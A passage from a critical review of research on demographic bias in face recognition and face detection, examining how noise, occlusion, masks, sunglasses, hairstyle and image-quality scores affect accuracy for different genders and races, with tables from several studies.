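| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 99.93 / 99.70 | 99.73 / 98.03 | 96.36 / 90.86 | 97.13 / 89.63 |
| Gaussian, σ = 30 | 99.83 / 99.36 | 99.23 / 96.66 | 94.56 / 86.46 | 93.60 / 82.80 |
| Gaussian, σ = 40 | 99.63 / 98.53 | 94.10 / 90.66 | 89.93 / 84.46 | 79.40 / 73.06 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.03 | 99.83 / 98.80 | 71.70 / 55.86 | 92.83 / 82.83 | 94.16 / 83.16 |
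| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.06 | 99.46 / 96.23 | 16.73 / 10.13 | 83.90 / 72.13 | 81.06 / 63.20 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.09 | 98.26 / 94.00 | 3.66 / 3.66 | 71.03 / 58.30 | 55.60 / 35.73 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise affects men and women equally, citing ResNet50, whose DoB rises only from 3.51 on clean photographs to 4.48 at σ = 40. But at σ = 30 its DoB is 7.64, which corresponds to a gap of 10.8 points between men and women. The gap then shrinks because men lose 14.2 points between σ = 30 and σ = 40 while women lose 9.7. From clean photographs to σ = 40, women lose more than men in every model except SENet50. The Gaussian noise table also gives ArcFace a DoB of 99.90 on clean photographs, but this is a misprint of the men's recognition rate. The salt-and-pepper table has the correct value, 0.16.

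The two kinds of noise can be compared fairly at levels where a model is about equally accurate on men. When ResNet50 recognises about 80% of the men's pairs, its accuracy is 6.3 points lower for women under Gaussian noise and 17.9 points lower under salt-and-pepper noise. SENet50 and LightCNN-29 also have wider gaps under salt-and-pepper noise at comparable levels. But when ResNet50 recognises about 94% of the men's pairs, the gaps are nearly equal, at 10.8 and 11.0 points. Salt-and-pepper noise disadvantages women more than the strongest Gaussian noise does, but it is too strong to say that Gaussian noise affects men and women equally.

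Majumdar and colleagues report that salt-and-pepper noise reduced accuracy more for white subjects than for Black subjects, while Gaussian noise affected both about equally. They explain the contrast between the two noises with t-SNE, a method for plotting long feature vectors in two dimensions. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the women's points cluster more tightly than the men's, which they take to mean more errors among women. This is weak evidence because t-SNE can distort distances and densities. Similarity scores between different women would be a more direct test.

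ArcFace's accuracy depends far more on the kind of noise than on the amount. It recognises 94.10% of the men's pairs at σ = 40 but only 3.66% at $p$ = 0.09, although the average change to the image is about the same. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, removes most isolated black and white pixels. It might prevent much of this failure with little computation, but the study tested no filters.

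### Finding the face before matching it

Before software can match a face, it has to detect it, which means drawing a box around each face in the photograph without identifying anyone. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested the detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 photographs with 15 distortions at five strengths each. They counted an error whenever a detector found a different number of faces in the distorted photograph than in the original.

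One of the study's four datasets had ratings of skin type and lighting. In that dataset, the error rate was 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin, and 9.6% for men and 8.9% for women. Errors rose with age in all four datasets. Lighting mattered more than skin type or gender, with errors on 12.5% of dimly lit photographs and 7.8% of bright ones. In dim light the gap between skin types almost disappeared, as the odds ratio fell from 1.09 to 1.03.

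A year later, in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues added three academic detectors and measured how far the boxes moved as well as whether they appeared. The detectors again did worse on people who were older, masculine-presenting, darker-skinned or dimly lit. The commercial detectors generally had gaps as large as those of the academic ones. On one dataset, brightening was the easiest distortion for five of the six detectors and noise the hardest.

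These gaps are the reverse of most gaps in the 2021 matching study, where women and white subjects lost more accuracy. A full system must detect a face before it can match it, so its recognition rate is the detection rate times the matching rate for detected faces. Suppose a detector finds 90% of one group's faces and 95% of another's, and the matcher then recognises 80% and 76% of them. The system would recognise about 72% of each group, so a test of the whole system would show almost no gap even though each step has one.

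### Quality scores as a remedy

Majumdar and colleagues also propose, again without testing it, combining the model's prediction with an image-quality score, which estimates how useful a photograph is for recognition. A low score can indicate that a match is unreliable, but it doesn't help identify the person. If low quality reduces the similarity score, the system misses more people, and under glare most of them would be white. If low quality lowers the threshold instead, the system accepts more strangers, as happened in the test with 14×14 probes. A more promising use is to reject the photograph and take another, which is possible at a passport office but not for a detective who has only a frame from a security camera.

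Rejection is only fair if the score itself is. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias*, tested four scoring methods with two recognition models. The most accurate method, SER-FIQ, runs the photograph through the recognition network 100 times, each time with different parts of the network randomly switched off. It then takes the average distance $\bar d$ between the resulting feature vectors and turns it into a quality score:

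$$q=\frac{2}{1+e^{\bar d}}$$

If all the vectors agree, $\bar d$ is 0 and the quality $q$ is 1. The quality falls toward 0 as the vectors spread apart.

SER-FIQ uses the recognition model, so it shares the model's weaknesses. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace missed 2.55% of white, 6.41% of Black and 6.63% of Asian pairs. When Terhörst and colleagues raised the quality threshold, SER-FIQ removed Black and Asian faces at a higher rate than white ones. Among the other methods, a commercial program kept the ethnic groups in roughly stable proportions, and FaceQnet gave Asian faces the highest scores.

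A fourth method was trained on MORPH. In the version Terhörst and colleagues used, 80% of the images showed Black people, but the method still rated Black faces lower when it used ArcFace's vectors. They concluded that bias passes mainly from the recognition model to the quality score. Majumdar and colleagues cite this work but say that bias passes from the quality score to the recognition model, and they do not mention the problem when they propose quality scores as a remedy.

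Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, measured how errors change when a system rejects the images that score lowest for quality. They tested eight scoring methods on 20,000 photographs balanced by race and sex. The methods designed for faces reduced missed matches most for white people in nearly every combination, and this advantage tended to be larger with the better methods. Three general-purpose methods did not consistently benefit any race more than the others, but two of them seemed to make recognition worse.

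However, they measured each group's improvement relative to its own starting error. If one group's misses fall from 2% to 1% and another's from 6% to 4%, the first improves more by this measure, although the gap between the groups narrows from four percentage points to three. Their results show that white people get the larger proportional benefit, but not whether rejection widens the gap in percentage points.

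More recent evidence is mixed. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025), Kabbani, Raja and colleagues examined the measures in the international standard for face image quality. They saw no clear difference between skin tones in the overall score, or between men and women in any measure. But darker skin received lower values on two measures related to light, average luminance and dynamic range. They judged this from graphs of the scores rather than statistical tests. In *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024), Dörsch, Schlett and colleagues cite a NIST evaluation in which several algorithms for detecting under- and overexposure also showed demographic bias. A system that relied on average luminance could reject usable photographs of Black people while accepting overexposed photographs of white people, which ArcFace failed to match.

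Bias in the scores can also be easy to miss. Dörsch and colleagues invented three groups with average quality scores of 72.3, 83.7 and 90.4. This case scored 0.93 out of 1 on a fairness measure based on the Gini coefficient, but 0.3 on a measure based on the share of each group that the system would reject, averaged over all thresholds.

How bias enters the scores is still an open question. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* that developers of recognition-oriented scores still usually take their training labels from recognition models. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, a 2025 paper on fair face recognition, also found visible differences between ethnic groups in the scores of CR-FIQA, the best method in Babnik and Štruc's test. Instead of taking labels from a recognition model, Jiang and colleagues had 100 people rate 5,004 surveillance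 images. This removes the direct link to a recognition model, though the raters may have their own biases.

A more specific fix for exposure is to measure it on the white of the eye, which has a similar colour in everyone. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment*, using studio photographs that they artificially brightened and darkened. It predicted recognition errors about as well as measuring the skin did. They also concluded that overexposure affected darker-skinned people more, the reverse of the 2021 result, and that underexposure affected both groups about equally. But they had only 17 darker-skinned subjects, and their curves show how fast errors fall from a fixed starting rate as the system discards bad images, not how much harm the exposure did. The method also needs a sharp view of the eyes, and in a face 28 pixels wide,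 the white of an eye covers a few pixels at most.

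## Covered faces and the explanation by facial regions

Blur, glare and noise damage the whole photograph, whereas a mask or a pair of sunglasses hides one part of the face and leaves the rest intact. Majumdar and colleagues covered faces partly to find out which parts the models need. They used software that marks 68 landmarks on a face to locate seven regions, then covered one region at a time in the probe image. The table gives the percentage of same-person MORPH pairs each model recognised (men / women):

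| Region covered | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 99.83 | 99.90 / 99.67 | 97.90 / 91.97 | 98.27 / 93.30 |
| Eyes | 98.13 / 92.00 | 96.06 / 86.10 | 70.73 / 48.43 | 52.26 / 48.10 |
| Nose | 94.23 / 79.83 | 92.40 / 74.96 | 74.56 / 61.26 | 71.11 / 62.26 |
| Mask area | 95.23 / 82.36 | 91.96 / 69.00 | 68.40 / 54.10 | 66.26 / 37.06 |
| Mouth | 99.96 / 99.36 | 99.76 / 98.10 | 96.83 / 88.50 | 97.93 / 90.50 |
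| Forehead | 99.96 / 99.53 | 99.63 / 99.06 | 94.96 / 83.30 | 95.33 / 87.70 |
| Left cheek | 100.00 / 99.60 | 99.80 / 98.66 | 96.30 / 84.10 | 96.90 / 90.00 |
| Right cheek | 99.96 / 99.66 | 99.86 / 99.00 | 96.67 / 87.06 | 97.36 / 89.20 |

Covering the eyes, nose or mask area reduced performance by far the most. Covering the mouth, the forehead or one cheek lowered the scores of LightCNN-29 and ArcFace by less than two points in either group. Majumdar and colleagues treat these smaller effects as insignificant, but covering the forehead lowered SENet50's score by 8.7 points for women and only 2.9 for men.

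Every model recognised fewer women than men under every cover. With the mask area covered, the gap was 23 points in ArcFace and 29 in ResNet50, the widest gender gap in the study's main tables. In LightCNN-29 and ArcFace, men led by 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations when the eyes, nose or mask area was covered, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 under the strongest blur, using the same rough conversion for both. Covers therefore seem to have reduced recognition of women more than of men in these two models, as well as exposing an existing difference. SENet50 showed no such increase, and ResNet50 showed one only with the mask area covered.

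The results for race are less uniform (white subjects / Black subjects, in per cent):

| Region covered | LightCNN-29 | ArcFace | SENet50 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 97.80 / 93.26 | 95.20 / 90.03 | 62.50 / 62.13 | 54.03 / 51.96 |
| Nose | 94.80 / 85.40 | 90.46 / 80.76 | 77.16 / 55.36 | 67.66 / 69.53 |
| Mask area | 93.23 / 91.11 | 87.76 / 85.03 | 78.33 / 64.53 | 49.53 / 66.43 |

For the other four regions, no model had a racial gap above two points. Covering the nose hurt Black subjects more in three of the four models, and ResNet50's small gap in the other direction could be chance. Covering the mask area gave white subjects a 13.8-point advantage in SENet50 and Black subjects a 16.9-point advantage in ResNet50. Both gaps are too large to be chance, so these results don't support a general claim about which race a mask disadvantages.

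### The argument from facial regions

Majumdar and colleagues use the occlusion results to explain the effects of the other distortions. They argue that the eyes, the nose and the area under a mask identify people better than the mouth, forehead or cheeks. Distortion changes which part of the face a model responds to most. For women and white subjects, the model shifts to less useful regions and so loses more accuracy.

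The evidence for the middle step comes from saliency maps. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Majumdar and colleagues took the responses of the last such layer, which form a coarse grid, stretched the grid to the size of the photograph and laid it over the face. On clean photographs, ArcFace responded mainly to the eyes and nose, and for Black subjects most of all to the nose. They report these shifts under distortion:

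| Distortion and model | Men | Women | White subjects | Black subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, LightCNN-29 | Nose to eyes | Eyes to mouth | To mouth | Upper to lower nose |
| Brightness, LightCNN-29 | Eyes to nose | Nose to right cheek | No features extracted | On the nose |
| Gaussian noise, LightCNN-29 | Nose to eyes | Nose to eyes | Nose to eyes | Nose to eyes |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, LightCNN-29 | Nose to eyes | Nose to left forehead | Eyes to hair | Nose to eyes |
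| Low resolution, ArcFace | To hair and other areas off the face | Same | Same | Same |

The pattern fits the argument, but it rests on example photographs, and Majumdar and colleagues do not count how many people in each group had the shift. The examples are also inconsistent about where the response starts. In the blur maps, LightCNN-29 starts with the nose for men and the eyes for women, while in the brightness maps the reverse is true. The two sets of maps should match before any distortion. They most likely differ because they show different photographs, in which case differences between individuals are as large as the shifts the argument relies on.

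Fu and Damer (2022), in *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, made maps for two ArcFace models on two large sets of faces. Individual maps varied so much with pose, expression and lighting that single examples would be almost no use for comparing groups. When averaged over whole groups, the maps were nearly identical. The groups differed only in how much their maps varied from one photograph to the next, and for men and women this difference was mostly at the forehead and chin. Fu and Damer added no distortions, so the maps could still shift under blur, but the average maps do not support the idea that ArcFace depends more on the nose for Black people.

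Even a consistent shift in the response would not show what caused the errors. The last layer's responses go through further calculations before they become a feature vector, and a strong response may have little effect on the similarity score. Glare may also wipe out detail in light skin and separately move the response elsewhere, without the move causing any of the errors.

The occlusion test is also a poor measure of how useful each region is. When the eyes and nose are visible, a model may not need the mouth, but the mouth could still help if the eyes were blurred. The test covered both eyes together but only one cheek at a time, which makes cheeks look less important than they may be.

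Covering a region also adds a patch with edges that don't appear on a clean face. This may explain why LightCNN-29 recognised more people of both sexes with the mask area covered than with only the nose covered, although a mask normally hides most of the nose too. LightCNN-29, ArcFace and SENet50 showed the same pattern for Black subjects. If only the amount of hidden information mattered, hiding more of the face should not have helped.

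### What would decide the matter

A better test would be to make maps for every pair and check whether a shift to the mouth predicts failure. If the explanation is right, men whose maps shift this way should fail about as often as women whose maps do. An experimenter could then sharpen only the eyes in each blurred photograph and measure how far the score recovers. The explanation predicts a much larger recovery for women, whereas men's and women's scores should recover by similar amounts if blur merely lowers everyone's scores toward the threshold.

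Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024), in *Fairness Under Cover*, came closest to the first part of this test. They added masks, sunglasses and other covers to one photograph in each pair from RFW, the set of face pairs from four ethnic groups, and tested four models. For each pair they found the set $I$ of important pixels, those that contributed at least 60% as much to the decision as the most important pixel did. They then calculated the share of these pixels that fell on the cover, $O$:

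$$\text{FOIR}=\frac{|I\cap O|}{|I|}$$

Unlike the 2021 maps, these are tied to the model's decision, and Mamede and colleagues measured them over the whole dataset. Among same-person pairs that the models failed to match, the share was highest for African faces in seven of eight combinations of model and severity of covering. They link this to the larger loss of accuracy on African faces.

Their error rates fit that link poorly. The table shows one model, a ResNet34 trained on equal numbers of people from each group, with one cover per face:

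| | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important pixels on the cover, in missed pairs | 47.6% | 37.0% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Same-person pairs missed | 32% | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| Different-person pairs falsely matched | 16% | 10% | 6% | 17% |

The model relied least on the cover for Asian faces, yet it missed slightly more Asian pairs than pairs from any other group. A ResNet50 trained on the same data showed the same mismatch. The share of attention on a useless region can therefore differ between groups without a matching difference in missed pairs, although the 2021 explanation depends on a link between the two.

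### Hair, make-up and face shape

Hair covers part of the face in many photographs, which offers a simpler explanation of the gender gap. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, used a program to label the pixels that show a face. Women's photographs had fewer face pixels because hair more often hid the ears and the sides of the face, and women's faces are smaller on average. They then blacked out everything outside the area that women's faces usually occupy, and matched each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose visible face had the most similar outline.

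On MORPH, women's rate of missed matches fell to men's level or slightly below it, with no change to the models. Balancing the use of make-up further improved the results for white women. In a set of Asian celebrity photographs, the gap narrowed but did not close. Women still had more false matches on MORPH, and their feature vectors lay closer together than men's. Albiero and colleagues suspect that face shape is the reason but did not test this.

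In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) balanced hairstyles by removing photographs of bald or bearded people, then keeping only photographs of men and women whose hair covered nearly the same pixels. With ArcFace, the distance $d'$ between men's and women's same-person scores fell from 0.283 to 0.003 for Black subjects and from 0.208 to 0.004 for white subjects.

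These figures are less decisive than they look, because few same-person pairs remained. Across 1,000 random subsets of the same size, the results varied so much that the balanced values lie only about 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations below the average. The evidence is much stronger for pairs of different Black people, where the distance between men and women fell from 0.509 to 0.129, which is about 20 standard deviations below the average for random subsets.

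Neither experiment added distortions, but both used MORPH, and their results suggest why women start with a smaller margin in the 2021 study. They may also explain why covering the face reduces performance more for women in LightCNN-29 and ArcFace. If hair already hides the sides of the face, a mask leaves less to compare. Repeating the 2021 experiment with balanced hairstyles would test this without saliency maps.

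### Sunglasses and masks

For a search of a gallery, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, used an app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 good photographs of white men and women. They searched with each person's latest photograph against older ones, for 575 people of each sex. Sunglasses did about as much harm as blur with σ = 4.6 or shrinking the face to 37×37 pixels, although the photograph still looked sharp. The table gives the percentage of searches that ranked the wrong person first (men / women):

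| Change to the probe | AdaFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sunglasses | 0 / 0.52 | 0 / 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 1.57 / 4.52 | 0.87 / 3.65 |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 0.87 / 3.30 | 0.70 / 3.65 |

Each search is 0.17% of the total, so AdaFace's 0.52% error rate represents three women. The combined conditions are more informative, as AdaFace misidentified 26 women and 9 men with both sunglasses and blur. Yet Tian and colleagues found that sunglasses reduced the margin between the right person's score and the highest wrong score almost equally, by 0.190 for men and 0.191 for women. Women had more errors because their margin was smaller to begin with. This resembles the effect of blur and gives no sign that hiding the eyes removes more information from women's faces than from men's.

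Tests of masks have found differences by race that depend on the type of error. Across the eight combinations that Mamede and colleagues tested, the models' rates of missed pairs for African and Caucasian faces were never more than two percentage points apart, but their false match rates were eight to ten points higher for African faces. Both groups shared one threshold. With separate thresholds set to equalise false match rates, the models would have missed more African pairs. If Majumdar and colleagues set thresholds by group, that could partly explain why covering the nose appeared to hurt recognition of Black subjects more.

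In *Mask-up*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024) drew masks on faces and tested four commercial and nine open-source programs on 14,722 images. Three of the commercial programs and five of the open-source ones were highly inaccurate and biased against non-white people. In the 1-to-1 test, each masked image was made from the photo it had to match, which should have made the task easier. A human check would not have solved the problem, since 85 volunteers were only 40% accurate on a similar task.

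An image generator can also be used to draw the hidden part of the face. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) removed the lower half of 400 faces. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete all of them, and Grok to complete 80. Two photographs of the same person had an average ArcFace score of 0.71, while the completed faces scored between 0.34 and 0.52 against the originals. Women's completed faces scored lower than men's with both ChatGPT and Gemini. The differences by race depended on the tool.

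Cooper and Farid also removed real masks from photographs of 91 US senators. ArcFace missed 8.1% of the restored faces at a threshold that lets through 1% of strangers, and 52.3% at a threshold that lets through one stranger in a million.

### Training models to use the whole face

The third remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose, but did not test, is to train models to rely equally on all regions of the face, so that losing one matters less. Strictly equal reliance could waste information, because some regions may differ more from person to person than others. It also would not help much where hair hides several regions at once.

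There is some direct evidence for a milder version, which is to train on partly covered faces. Tian and colleagues estimated that under 4% of the images in WebFace4M, a common training set, show dark sunglasses. They trained models on 500,000 of its images and raised the share with sunglasses from zero to 23%. In searches with sunglasses, the rate of wrong identifications among white women fell by 43%, or by 57% when the extra training images were artificial. With either kind of image, the final model identified every man correctly. Accuracy on ordinary tests barely changed.

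Adding sunglasses to the gallery photographs avoids retraining the model, but it worked less well and helped men more than women. It undid 36 to 38% of the shift in men's scores and 28 to 29% of the shift in women's. Retraining is the more promising remedy, but the experiment tested only one kind of face covering and one race, so it does not show that a model trained this way would treat groups more equally under blur or glare.

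After the 2021 study, Mittal, Singh, Vatsa and other colleagues proposed a way to score datasets for fairness, privacy and compliance with regulation. The fairness score depends partly on how well a dataset represents different groups. Such a score can show that a group is missing, but equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) trained a model from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, and the gender gap in accuracy remained.

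Balanced data did not solve the problem of covered faces either. Mamede and colleagues trained two network designs on a set with 7,000 people from each of four ethnic groups, and again on a larger set that followed the make-up of the world's population. When faces were covered, the models trained on the balanced set had a larger spread in accuracy between groups in three of four comparisons. The larger set had about 50% more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. But a training set can have equal numbers of people from every group and still contain few covered, blurred or overexposed faces, and a fairness score based only on the number of people would not detect that.
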